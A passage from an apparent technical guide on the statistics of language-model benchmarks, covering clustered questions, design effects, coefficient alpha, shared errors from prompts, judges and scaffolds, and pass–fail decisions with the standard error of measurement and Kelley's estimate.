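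With few clusters the result tends to be too small, because the analyst measures deviations from an average of those same clusters. For four equal passages, multiplying by √(4/3) corrects this and raises the 15 points to 17. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites a rule of thumb from the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that about 50 clusters are needed. It adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

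Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered benchmarks and also found that clustered standard errors gave intervals with the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was accurate at every size, though they again drew the data from the distributions this method assumes. Their settings imply an average correlation of about 0.6 within clusters, higher than on any of the three benchmarks Miller measured.

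Two other methods usually give similar results on large benchmarks. Chandrahas's software uses a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters instead of single questions. An analyst can also fit a regression with a random effect for each cluster. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the regression matches Miller's formula if the correlation is the same within every cluster. A disagreement between the two therefore suggests that some clusters are more tightly correlated than others, in which case Miller's formula still estimates the correct variance.

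### How strong are the correlations on real benchmarks?

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP's questions require reasoning about the facts in a paragraph, and RACE-H contains reading questions from school examinations. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so each cluster consists of the translations of one problem.

| | DROP | MGSM | RACE-H |
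|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9,622 | 2,500 | 3,498 |
| Clusters | 588 | 250 | 1,045 |
| Clustered standard error divided by the usual one | 3.05 | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| Correlation within clusters | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Effective question count | 1,030 | 710 | 2,890 |

The last two rows are calculated from the ratios. Squaring DROP's ratio of 3.05 gives a design effect of 9.3. DROP averages 16.4 questions per passage, so r is (9.3 − 1) / (16.4 − 1), or 0.54. This calculation assumes clusters of equal size, and the correlations are somewhat lower if sizes vary. The effective question count doesn't depend on that assumption, because it is the number of questions divided by the squared ratio.

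RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but almost three times the effective count. DROP's effective count is limited to 588 / 0.54, or about 1,090, and more questions about the same passages would barely raise it. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's confidence intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined when language models that cite sources name individual people, using 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and an effective count of 407 independent answers.

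An analyst should estimate such correlations within comparable groups. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the example of a model that repeatedly judges whether answers are correct. An accurate judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones nearly every time. Pooling the right and wrong answers makes this accuracy look like strongly correlated error. In one comparison in *Who Gets Named*, pooling two groups of prompts raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

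### Does the shared error cancel when models are compared?

It cancels only if the passage helps or hurts all models equally. Passages add two effects to those of models and questions. P is the passage effect, which is positive if the passage is easy for every model. MP is a model's particular strength or weakness on that passage, perhaps because it knows the subject well. With C passages,

relative error variance = Var(MP) / C + [Var(MQ) + Var(R)] / n

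absolute error variance = relative error variance + Var(P) / C + Var(Q) / n

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions on 100 passages. Let Var(P) be 0.04, Var(MP) 0.01, Var(Q) 0.05, and Var(MQ) and Var(R) together 0.10. The standard errors, in points, are then:

| | Ignoring passages | Allowing for passages |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Difference between two models on the same questions | 1.5 | 2.0 |

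The correlation within passages is 0.25 for one model's results but 0.09 for the differences between two models, because P cancels out of the differences. *Who Gets Named* notes that shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise, so widening their error bars by the ordinary design effect would correct in the wrong direction. The appropriate correction uses the correlation of the differences.

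An analyst can calculate the clustered standard error of the difference between two models by applying the clustered formula to the differences between their results. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models that are 2.7 points apart on MGSM. The clustered standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the gap is not significant. Ignoring the clusters would reduce the standard error to about 1.0 and make the gap look significant.

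*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* provides newer measurements of the part that does not cancel. It compared neighbouring models in the top ten of a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. Within subjects, the differences between two models had a median correlation of 0.001. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of nearly 2, because each subject has about 859 questions. The largest correlation, 0.036, gives a design effect of 31.5.

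The design effects were small for pairs of models that succeeded and failed on nearly the same questions. They were between 1.0 and 1.4 for the four pairs whose results correlated at 0.90 or more, and between 3.5 and 31.5 for the four pairs with correlations below 0.6. One would expect this if similar models are strong in the same subjects, because those shared strengths also cancel when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

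The study counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a true gap of that size 80% of the time, which requires the gap to be at least 2.8 standard errors. Allowing for subjects raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six out of nine. The 1.9-point gap between the fifth and sixth models fell from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6, and the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth fell to 2.6, which is still significant by the usual threshold.

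### Are subjects clusters?

*GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the decision to cluster questions by subject depends on how the data were sampled, so correlation within subjects is not enough to justify it. Clustering is appropriate if MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are a random facet, standing for academic knowledge in general. It overstates the error if they are a fixed facet, meaning that every new version of the benchmark would cover the same 14. Passages are easier to classify as random, because hardly anyone cares about the particular texts in a reading test.

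The number of unresolved gaps depends on how the questions are grouped. When *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* divided them into random groups, the number returned to four. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping by difficulty gave nine. The nine is weak evidence of sampling error because difficulty levels are not a sample from a larger set.

### Why does alpha rise when errors correlate?

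Alpha includes all covariance between questions in true-score variance. Across models, two questions on different passages have a covariance of Var(M). Two questions on the same passage have a covariance of Var(M) + Var(MP), because a model that does unusually well on one tends to do well on the other. Alpha therefore includes part of the error shared by questions on the same passage in true-score variance, and so overstates the test's reliability.

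Let Var(M) and Var(MP) both be 0.01, and let Var(MQ) and Var(R) add up to 0.18. The table compares alpha with the reliability that the test would have if each repetition used new passages:

| Test | Alpha | Reliability with new passages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 passages, 10 questions on each | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 4 passages, 100 questions on each | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 40 passages, 10 questions on each | 0.96 | 0.93 |

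The two longer tests have the same number of questions and almost the same alpha, but the one with only four passages is much less reliable. Its reliability cannot exceed 0.80, however many questions are added to those passages. A developer who applied the Spearman–Brown formula to the short test's alpha would miss this difference, because the formula predicts a reliability of 0.96 for both longer tests. Using alpha also understates the standard error of measurement, which for the short test comes out at 6.9 points instead of the correct 8.4.

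Psychometricians call a group of questions that share a passage or source a testlet. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) examined two reading tests with four testlets each and found that traditional coefficients substantially overestimated reliability. Zimmerman, Zumbo and Lalonde (1993) showed that alpha can exceed the reliability when errors correlate. Questions that reflect ability to different degrees lower alpha, so the two effects can partly cancel.

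Sijtsma and Pfadt disagree that correlated errors invalidate alpha as a lower bound. They argue that shared influences are part of the true score if they recur every time, so alpha remains a lower bound for repetitions under the same conditions. The example is consistent with their argument. If the four passages stay the same and only the questions about them change, Var(MP) becomes part of the true-score variance, and the short test's reliability is 0.74, slightly above its alpha of 0.72.

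Their argument therefore supports treating alpha as a lower bound on reliability for these particular passages. It doesn't cover how models would compare on other texts, which is what a reading benchmark is usually meant to measure. Even for the same passages, alpha can be too high if the model answers all the questions about a passage in one conversation. A chance misreading may then spoil several answers in one run and not recur in the next, which violates the lower bound's assumption of independent errors. Asking each question in a separate conversation avoids this problem.

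When the groups are fixed, alpha tends to be too low, as Lee and Harris explain for tests that always cover the same content categories. They recommend stratified alpha, which estimates the error within each category and adds up the results. For the short test with fixed passages, stratified alpha gives the correct value of 0.74. Alpha calculated from a single table of results can therefore be too high if the test would use new passages and too low if it would reuse the same ones.

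### Treating each passage as one unit

The simplest remedy is to add up each model's correct answers on each passage and calculate alpha from these passage scores, treating each passage as a single question. Scores on different passages share only Var(M), so no shared error enters their covariances. For the short test, this gives an alpha of 0.59, the correct reliability for new passages.

Passages of different lengths need a further adjustment, because a model's true score on 20 questions varies more than its true score on ten. Lee and Harris describe a coefficient by Raju that allows for this:

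reliability = [1 − (sum of passage-score variances) / Var(X)] / [1 − Σλ²]

Here λ is a passage's share of the questions. When every passage has the same number of questions, the formula is the same as alpha. With three passages of 20, 10 and 10 questions, Σλ² is 0.375, and the coefficient is about 7% higher than alpha calculated from the same three scores.

The remedy has drawbacks. The analyst can't tell from passage scores which individual questions are faulty, and still needs the original table for that. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few passages. For ten models and four passages, the 95% interval around 0.59 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. The coefficient will usually be lower too, which test publishers may not welcome. *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?* (1996) discusses this consequence for the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose 1994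 version put much more emphasis on questions about passages.

A developer can reduce the problem by writing fewer questions about more passages. Suppose a new passage costs as much as a questions. For a fixed budget, the error variance is proportional to (a + m) × [1 + (m − 1) × r] / m, which is smallest when

m = √[a × (1 − r) / r]

If a passage costs as much as ten questions, the best number of questions per passage for estimating a single model's score precisely is about three with DROP's correlation of 0.54 and about ten with RACE-H's 0.09. The correlation is usually lower for comparisons between models, so more questions per passage are worthwhile.

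### Near-duplicate and memorised questions

Reworded copies of one problem form a cluster even if the benchmark doesn't label them as one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* mentions near-duplicates and questions written from a common template as sources of correlation, but measures only the effect of subjects. MGSM provides some indirect evidence, because translations of a problem are a kind of near-duplicate. Their correlation is only 0.28, partly because a model may solve a problem in one language and not in another. Copies in a single language would probably correlate more strongly.

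Duplicates can make a benchmark less precise than it would be without them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 questions are unique, and the other 500 are five versions each of 100 problems. The effective question count is 1,000 / (1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between versions. If r is 1, the count is 333, because each repeated problem counts five times as much as a unique one. Keeping one version of each would raise it to 600. If r is 0.28, as on MGSM, keeping all versions is slightly better, at 641. Averaging the versions of each problem and counting the average as one question gives 664 in this case, and never gives less than 600.

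Memorised questions can cluster by source. If a model saw an exam paper during training, it may do well on every question from that paper. This advantage is part of MP, so it does not cancel when two models are compared unless the other model has seen the paper too. Clustering the standard error by source would widen it to reflect the uneven exposure. Memorisation rarely lowers a score, so it also inflates the model's average, which clustering would not correct.

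## Which errors remain however many questions are asked?

Asking more questions does not remove errors caused by the prompt template, the judge, or the software that turns a model into an agent, because these affect every question in a run. If the template suits one model better than another, that model will have the same advantage on the next 1,000 questions as on the first 100. A difficult passage, however, affects only the questions about it, so adding new passages reduces the resulting error.

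### How a shared error limits reliability

Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a variance of 0.010, which is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each model also gains or loses a few points depending on how well the template suits it. This shared error has a variance of 0.001, or a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The errors specific to single questions have a variance of 0.15. Then

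reliability = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.001 + 0.15/n)

Only the last term shrinks as n grows, so the reliability cannot exceed 0.010 / 0.011 = 0.91.

Alpha doesn't reveal this limit because, as with passages, it counts the shared error as true-score variance:

alpha = (0.010 + 0.001) / (0.010 + 0.001 + 0.15/n)

| Questions | Reliability | Alpha | SEM, in points | SEM calculated from alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
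| 100 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Alpha becomes more misleading as the test gets longer. With 1,000 questions, the actual SEM is almost three times the SEM calculated from alpha. Rerunning the benchmark with the same template doesn't help either, because each model gets the same advantage again.

The variance of 0.001 covers relative error only. A template that costs every model 5 points would add to the absolute error.

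### How high is the ceiling with one judge?

Anand measured such a ceiling for benchmarks graded by a language model, using 350,000 judgments in which nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5, usually three times each. The 42 systems tested were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The questions came from three benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard) and from a set that Anand built.

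Let Var(M) be the variance between systems. Var(MJ) is the variance of a judge's particular leanings for or against a system, apart from the judge's general leniency. With one judge and unlimited questions,

ceiling = Var(M) / [Var(M) + Var(MJ)]

The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable. Anand's panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate that ran through another provider. Leaving these out raised every ceiling:

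| Questions | Ceiling with nine judges in the panel | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |

Each figure is for grading by only one judge from the panel. Anand concludes that one current judge cannot reach 0.80 on MT-Bench with any number of questions. But the 95% interval around 0.798 runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so that conclusion is uncertain.

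Having too few questions also limits reliability. Using the panel of nine, Anand calculates that reaching a reliability of 0.80 on 30 MT-Bench questions takes the average of 25 judges, most of them needed only to compensate for the shortage of questions. The study's variance components imply that even with unlimited judges, reliability on 30 questions would reach only about 0.82, because some systems happen to be better at those questions. On MT-Bench's full 80 questions, about five judges would be enough to reach 0.80.

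The grading instructions also affect the ceiling. MT-Bench has its own template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for some subjects. Using these instead of a general 0–5 rubric raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 with the same systems, questions and eight judges. (The six current judges also had a ceiling of 0.798, by coincidence.) Before Anand matched the two sets of data, the higher ceiling was 0.804, and one judge would have needed 860 questions to reach 0.80. After matching, no number of questions was enough, so a required number means little when the target is this close to the ceiling.

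### Is it easier to judge which answer is better?

Anand also had four judges compare each system's answer with GPT-4o mini's and pick the better one. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. This test covered only 11 systems, but the lower end of the interval is above every ceiling in the table.

The systems' win rates also ranged from 10% to 87%, and such a wide spread raises any reliability coefficient. The judges' leanings still had a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, so with one judge and unlimited questions, two systems' win rates would have to differ by about 9 points to be significantly different.

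Comparing answers in pairs introduces another error, because the order of the answers affects which one wins. A system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so the error would remain even if every system came first every time. Averaging over both orders removes this error.

### Can better questions raise the ceiling?

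Var(M) increases when the questions separate systems more strongly. For the fourth set, Anand wrote 71 candidate questions and had a judge outside the panel grade five systems' answers. Anand kept the 38 questions whose scores varied most between systems, and the main study used 30 of them. Differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the score variance on these questions, compared with 4.5% on MT-Bench.

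But the gain disappeared when Anand kept only the ten frontier models, for which the share was 1.9%. Only Arena-Hard, at 15.7%, still separated them well. Range restriction therefore also lowers the ceiling. In the worked example, reducing the true-score variance from 0.010 to 0.001 with the same shared error would lower the ceiling from 0.91 to 0.50.

Anand also collected 17 improvements that papers had reported on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. Anand calculates that two systems graded by one judge on 80 questions must differ by 0.54 points to be told apart, and none of the 17 improvements was that large. This threshold may be too strict, because it assumes that the judge's bias for one system is unrelated to its bias for the other. If a paper compares two versions of the same model, the judge may score both too high or both too low, and part of the shared error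 cancels.

Repeated grading shows how consistent a judge is with itself, but not whether it favours certain systems. Even the measured consistency can be wrong. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeat requests returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, because the service that connected to the judges saved responses, so the judges seemed to have no random variation. Anand discovered the fault from the replies' identification numbers.

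### Why do confidence intervals become less trustworthy on longer tests?

The usual confidence interval narrows as questions are added, but a shared error keeps it centred away from the model's true score. In the worked example, a 95% interval that ignores the shared error would contain the true score 87% of the time with 100 questions, 52% with 1,000 and 19% with 10,000.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judges each graded every match with five prompts, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations. Intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for differences between judges and prompts contained it at least 95% of the time.

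A longer test helps some benchmarks more than others. Messing also analysed AILuminate, a benchmark on which judges decide whether a model's responses are safe. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and interactions between judges and prompts for another 12.4%. Adding questions reduces neither part, so even an unlimited number would lower the standard error by at most a quarter.

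MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Differences between its questions were the largest source of variance, and all the effects of prompt wording together explained only 2.7%. Asking unlimited questions would reduce the standard error by more than half.

These percentages apply to the average score, not the ranking of models. Much of the 43.8% comes from judges' general leniency, which cancels out when one judge grades every model. Messing's analysis omits judges' leanings towards particular models, so it can't provide a ceiling like Anand's.

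The 2.7% also depends on the design, which used 200 questions and four prompts. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the standard error from the choice of questions would be only about 0.3 points, so the 1.4-point range between prompts would matter more if it persisted. A developer therefore has to measure the shared error on each benchmark at its intended length.

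### How much does prompt wording matter?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure. It comes from altering benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos or stray quotation marks, or by paraphrasing. For most open-weight models, differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance in whether answers were right. The share was more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU, the share across the models was over half.

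Messing's 2.7% is a share of the variance of an average over many questions, whereas Romanou and colleagues analysed single results. Suppose a typing error makes a model fail 50 questions it would have answered correctly and pass 50 it would have failed. These 100 results change, but the total score stays the same. Only a change in the average score persists on a long benchmark. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their figure includes ordinary variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper limit on the effect of the alterations.

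Some of their alterations did change average scores. The worst paraphrase lowered scores by at most 1.2 points on average for seven of the eight models, and by 5.7 for GPT-5. The worst changes to the spelling or spacing of words lowered scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Adding characters around the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point and the smallest Llama model's by 21.6. Because these losses differ between models, they don't cancel when models are compared.

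A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though one swap between two nearly equal models was enough to count as a change. When the prompt contained no worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation produced rankings with a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original order, about what two swaps between adjacent models would produce. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67.

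Prompts can also seem to matter because the scoring is too rigid. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. When they scored models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by the probabilities assigned to the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was about half a point. The average rank correlation between templates, for four open-weight models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

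On GPQA Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so scoring doesn't explain everything. A judge isn't always necessary either, since a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's on mathematics problems.

Messing's study contains a similar case. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt, which did not tell models to answer with a letter and produced many replies that were cut off before the answer. Counting these incomplete replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. An evaluator should therefore read some of the failed answers before treating a large prompt effect as measurement error.

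Even with good scoring, results on single questions vary more than averages do. When people checked a sample of the answers for Hua and colleagues, 27% of questions had both right and wrong answers across the 12 templates. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) used 100 prompt variants and found that comparisons between models depended more on the subject of the questions than on the prompt.

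### Does a ranking of agents also rank the models?

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how this affects the reliability of rankings on nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of models alone, which are meant to hold across scaffolds, had reliabilities of only 0.148 to 0.841.

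Unlimited tasks would raise the figures for models by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the figure would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Their estimate for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577.

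Messing examined results from 17 models and six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. A model's advantage or disadvantage with a particular scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If each model runs with only one scaffold, two models must differ by almost 10 points before the gap is good evidence of a difference between the models themselves, however many tasks they attempt. The leaderboard's error bars include only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks.

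A company buying a finished agent can ignore this limit, because the scaffold's advantage is then part of the true score.

### How can an evaluator measure and reduce a shared error?

Varying the shared condition and averaging the results reduces this error. Using k templates divides the shared variance by k, provided that each template's effects are independent of the others'. An evaluator can do this without generating more answers by splitting 1,000 questions evenly among four templates, using the same split for every model. In the worked example, this lowers the shared variance from 0.001 to 0.00025 and raises the reliability from 0.90 to 0.96.

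The same method works for judges. When Anand averaged random groups of two or three judges, the remaining variance from their leanings was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted amount. On AILuminate, Messing projected that three judges and three prompts would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Using five prompts and eight repetitions with the same three judges would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one prompt.

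Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for asking a different one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had each judge choose the better of two answers several times. Errors in the same judge's repeated verdicts were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. On one dataset, using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

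The benchmark itself can also be a shared condition if the goal is to rank models on agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

A small pilot can show whether any of this is necessary. Suppose five models' scores change by +7, +3, 0, −2 and −5 points when the template changes. The variance of these changes is 21.3. If the limited number of questions gives each change a standard error of 1.5 points, that accounts for 2.25 of the variance and leaves about 19. Two templates contribute to each change, so the shared variance per template is half of this, 9.5, which gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

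Five models and two templates are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for this standard deviation runs from roughly 1.6 to 9 points. The developer would still learn from the pilot that more questions may not be the best use of the budget.

### Why does an error that every condition shares stay invisible?

Averaging removes only errors that differ between conditions. If every judge overrates a model by 3 points, its average score is also 3 points too high. The error becomes part of the model's true score, and the analysis can't detect it because all the judges share it.

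AI judges make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how two sentences were logically related, and counted as correct the answer that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for correlated errors, nine such judges provide as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

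All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of these mistakes may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested recent GPT, Claude and Grok models, which identified the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Still, their majority vote was right more often (93.3%) than that of a mixed panel of 11 judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones (91.5%).

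These correlations concern single verdicts. Mistakes that the judges share have little effect on a ranking if they affect all models equally, but they distort it if they favour certain models, such as those that write long answers. Anand found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the three public question sets. Longer answers may be better, but if all judges overrate length, adding judges will make the ranking more reliable without correcting the error.

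Anand compared reliability with accuracy on SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by experts. Expanding the design from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's rank correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stopped improving before the largest design.

Finding a mistake that the judges on a panel share requires a standard from outside the panel. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* used known claims as that standard and found that the judge tended to accept missing claims. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges on a small set of examples with trusted labels.

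Those labels should combine several experts' ratings. On SummEval, the variance of experts' leanings towards particular systems was 0.34 times the true variance between systems, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 times for language-model judges. Using a single expert would therefore limit reliability to about 0.75, a lower ceiling than with a single model.

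## Can one score show that a model meets a required level?

One score can show that a model meets a required level if it is far enough above that level relative to the standard error of measurement (SEM). A benchmark's reliability doesn't show how far is enough, because it describes how well the test separates a group of models. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the SEM is 3.2 points. If the pass mark is 80%, a model with a true score of 90% will pass almost every time, while a model with a true score of 81% will fail 38% of the time, even though the reliability is the same for both.

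Even with the SEM, estimating what share of decisions will be right requires strong assumptions about how true scores and errors are distributed, according to *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work from three American professional associations.

### Testing one score against a pass mark

Suppose a customer requires a model to answer at least 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, and the model gets 83% on 200 such questions. The standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 200), or 2.7 points, so the score is 1.13 standard errors above the pass mark. A model with a true score of exactly 80% would do at least this well about 13% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.13), so the score is weak evidence that the model meets the requirement.

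For significance at the 5% level, the score must be 1.645 standard errors above the pass mark. If the score stayed at 83%, this would take

n = 0.83 × 0.17 × (1.645 / 0.03)² ≈ 425 questions

This shortcut slightly overstates the evidence, because it calculates the standard error from the observed score of 83%, while the p-value assumes a true score of 80%. An exact binomial calculation gives a p-value of 0.17, and using the standard error for 80% raises the required number of questions to about 480.

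A developer should plan for more than 480 questions. A model with a true score of 83% will score below 83% about half the time, so with 480 questions it would have only an even chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,050 questions.

The calculation leaves out several errors:

- **Shared errors.** If the choice of prompt adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the p-value of 0.13 rises to 0.18. Even with unlimited questions it would be 0.07, so a score of 83% with one prompt could never be significant.
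- **Clusters.** If the 200 questions come from a few passages, the standard error is larger than 2.7 points.
- **Repeated attempts.** A model with a true score of 80% has a 17% chance of scoring at least 83% on any one test. If its developer tries five tests with different questions and reports the best, the chance is about 60%.

It also can't detect memorised questions, which raise the true score itself.

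### Kelley's estimate

A p-value of 0.13 does not mean that there is a 13% chance that the model falls short. That chance also depends on how common such models are. The statistician Truman Kelley proposed a way to use information about the group when estimating one test-taker's true score:

estimated true score = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

The formula gives the straight line that best predicts T from X. Its slope is Cov(T, X) / Var(X), which equals Var(T) / Var(X), the reliability. The estimate is therefore the model's own score when the reliability is 1 and the group mean when it is 0.

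High scores are more often lucky than unlucky, so the estimate of a model's true score should be lower than its observed score. In the earlier example, four models had true scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a coin toss added or subtracted 5 points. Only the best model with a lucky toss could score 95, so a model that scores 95 must have a true score of 90. Kelley's estimate is 0.83 × 95 + 0.17 × 75, or 91.7. It is slightly too high because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship between observed and true scores, which holds only approximately in this example.

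The main argument for the estimate is that it has a smaller error on average. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, gives the two error variances:

error variance of the score = Var(X) × (1 − reliability)

error variance of Kelley's estimate = Var(X) × reliability × (1 − reliability)

For leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and a reliability of 0.50, the typical error falls from 2.1 to 1.5 points. A related result doesn't even require the models to be a random sample. The James–Stein estimator also pulls scores towards a common value, and *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) notes that its expected total squared error is always lower than that of the original scores if the errors are independent and normally distributed. (When the common value is the group's own average, this takes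 at least four models.)

But a lower total error doesn't make the estimate fairer to each model. Brennan objects that the estimate is biased for individuals, and that a test-taker who belongs to several groups gets a different estimate from each. Suppose the model that scored 83% on 200 questions belongs both to the recent leading models, which average 88%, and to its developer's models, which average 76%. If true scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability is 9 / (9 + 7.1), or 0.56.

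| Group | Group mean | Kelley's estimate | Chance that the true score is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent leading models | 88% | 85.2% | 99.5% |
| The developer's models | 76% | 79.9% | 48% |

The last column assumes that true scores and errors are normally distributed. The model's answers are the same in both rows, but it clearly passes in one and narrowly fails in the other. The choice of group can also change rankings, because when each model's estimated true score moves towards its own group's mean, a model can overtake another that scored higher. The order stays the same if all the estimates move towards the same mean.

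Kelley's estimate is useful for predictions, such as which of several models will do best on new questions. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model has met a requirement, because other models' results could decide the outcome and the developer would have a reason to argue for a favourable group. Still, a surprisingly high score from a developer whose other models do much worse is a good reason to test again. A longer test largely settles the disagreement. If the model also scored 83% on 2,000 questions, the two estimates would be 83.4% and 82.5%.

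### How often are pass–fail decisions right?

Psychometricians use two measures of pass–fail decisions for a group. Classification consistency is the share of test-takers who would get the same result on two independent tests. Classification accuracy is the share whose result agrees with their true score. Lee and Harris divide the misclassified test-takers into false positives, who pass although their true score is too low, and false negatives, who fail although it is high enough.

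Lee and colleagues calculated both measures for the examination they had divided into two forms of 40 questions. The pass mark on the first form was 29, which about 30% of people reached. Coefficient alpha was 0.874, 87% of people got the same result on both forms, and the estimated accuracy was 0.89 to 0.90. A second examination had forms of 31 questions from three subjects, and about half the people passed. Its alpha was 0.73, 77% got the same result on both forms, and the estimated accuracy was 0.81 to 0.83. Accuracy is higher than consistency because only one of the two results it compares contains error.

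These shares depend on the pass mark, although they look similar to the reliabilities. The leading models' scores have an average of 85%, a standard deviation of 3 points and a reliability of 0.50. If scores and errors are normally distributed, a pass mark of 85% classifies 75% of the models correctly. Raising the pass mark to 91% increases this share to 98%, because nearly all models are then far below it. However, only about 6% of the models that pass would have true scores that reach the pass mark.

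Failing every model without testing would be even more accurate, at 99.8%. Lee and Harris warn about the same problem with an example in which 95% of test-takers have mastered a subject. Passing everyone is then right 95% of the time, but every person who has not mastered it also passes. Cohen's kappa adjusts consistency for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (consistency − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

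On the first examination, two unrelated sets of results with a 30% pass rate would agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.69. On the second examination, kappa is about 0.53.

For a single model, an analyst can estimate the chance q of passing a new test. The consistency, or the chance that two such tests give the same result, is then q² + (1 − q)². Michael Subkoviak proposed this approach in 1976 and suggested using either the observed score or Kelley's estimate as the true score. For the model that scored 83% on 200 questions, the observed score gives a q of 0.89 and a consistency of 0.80. Kelley's estimate of 79.9% gives a consistency of only 0.50, the same as the chance that two coin tosses match. Consistency for one model therefore depends on the same disputed choice of group.

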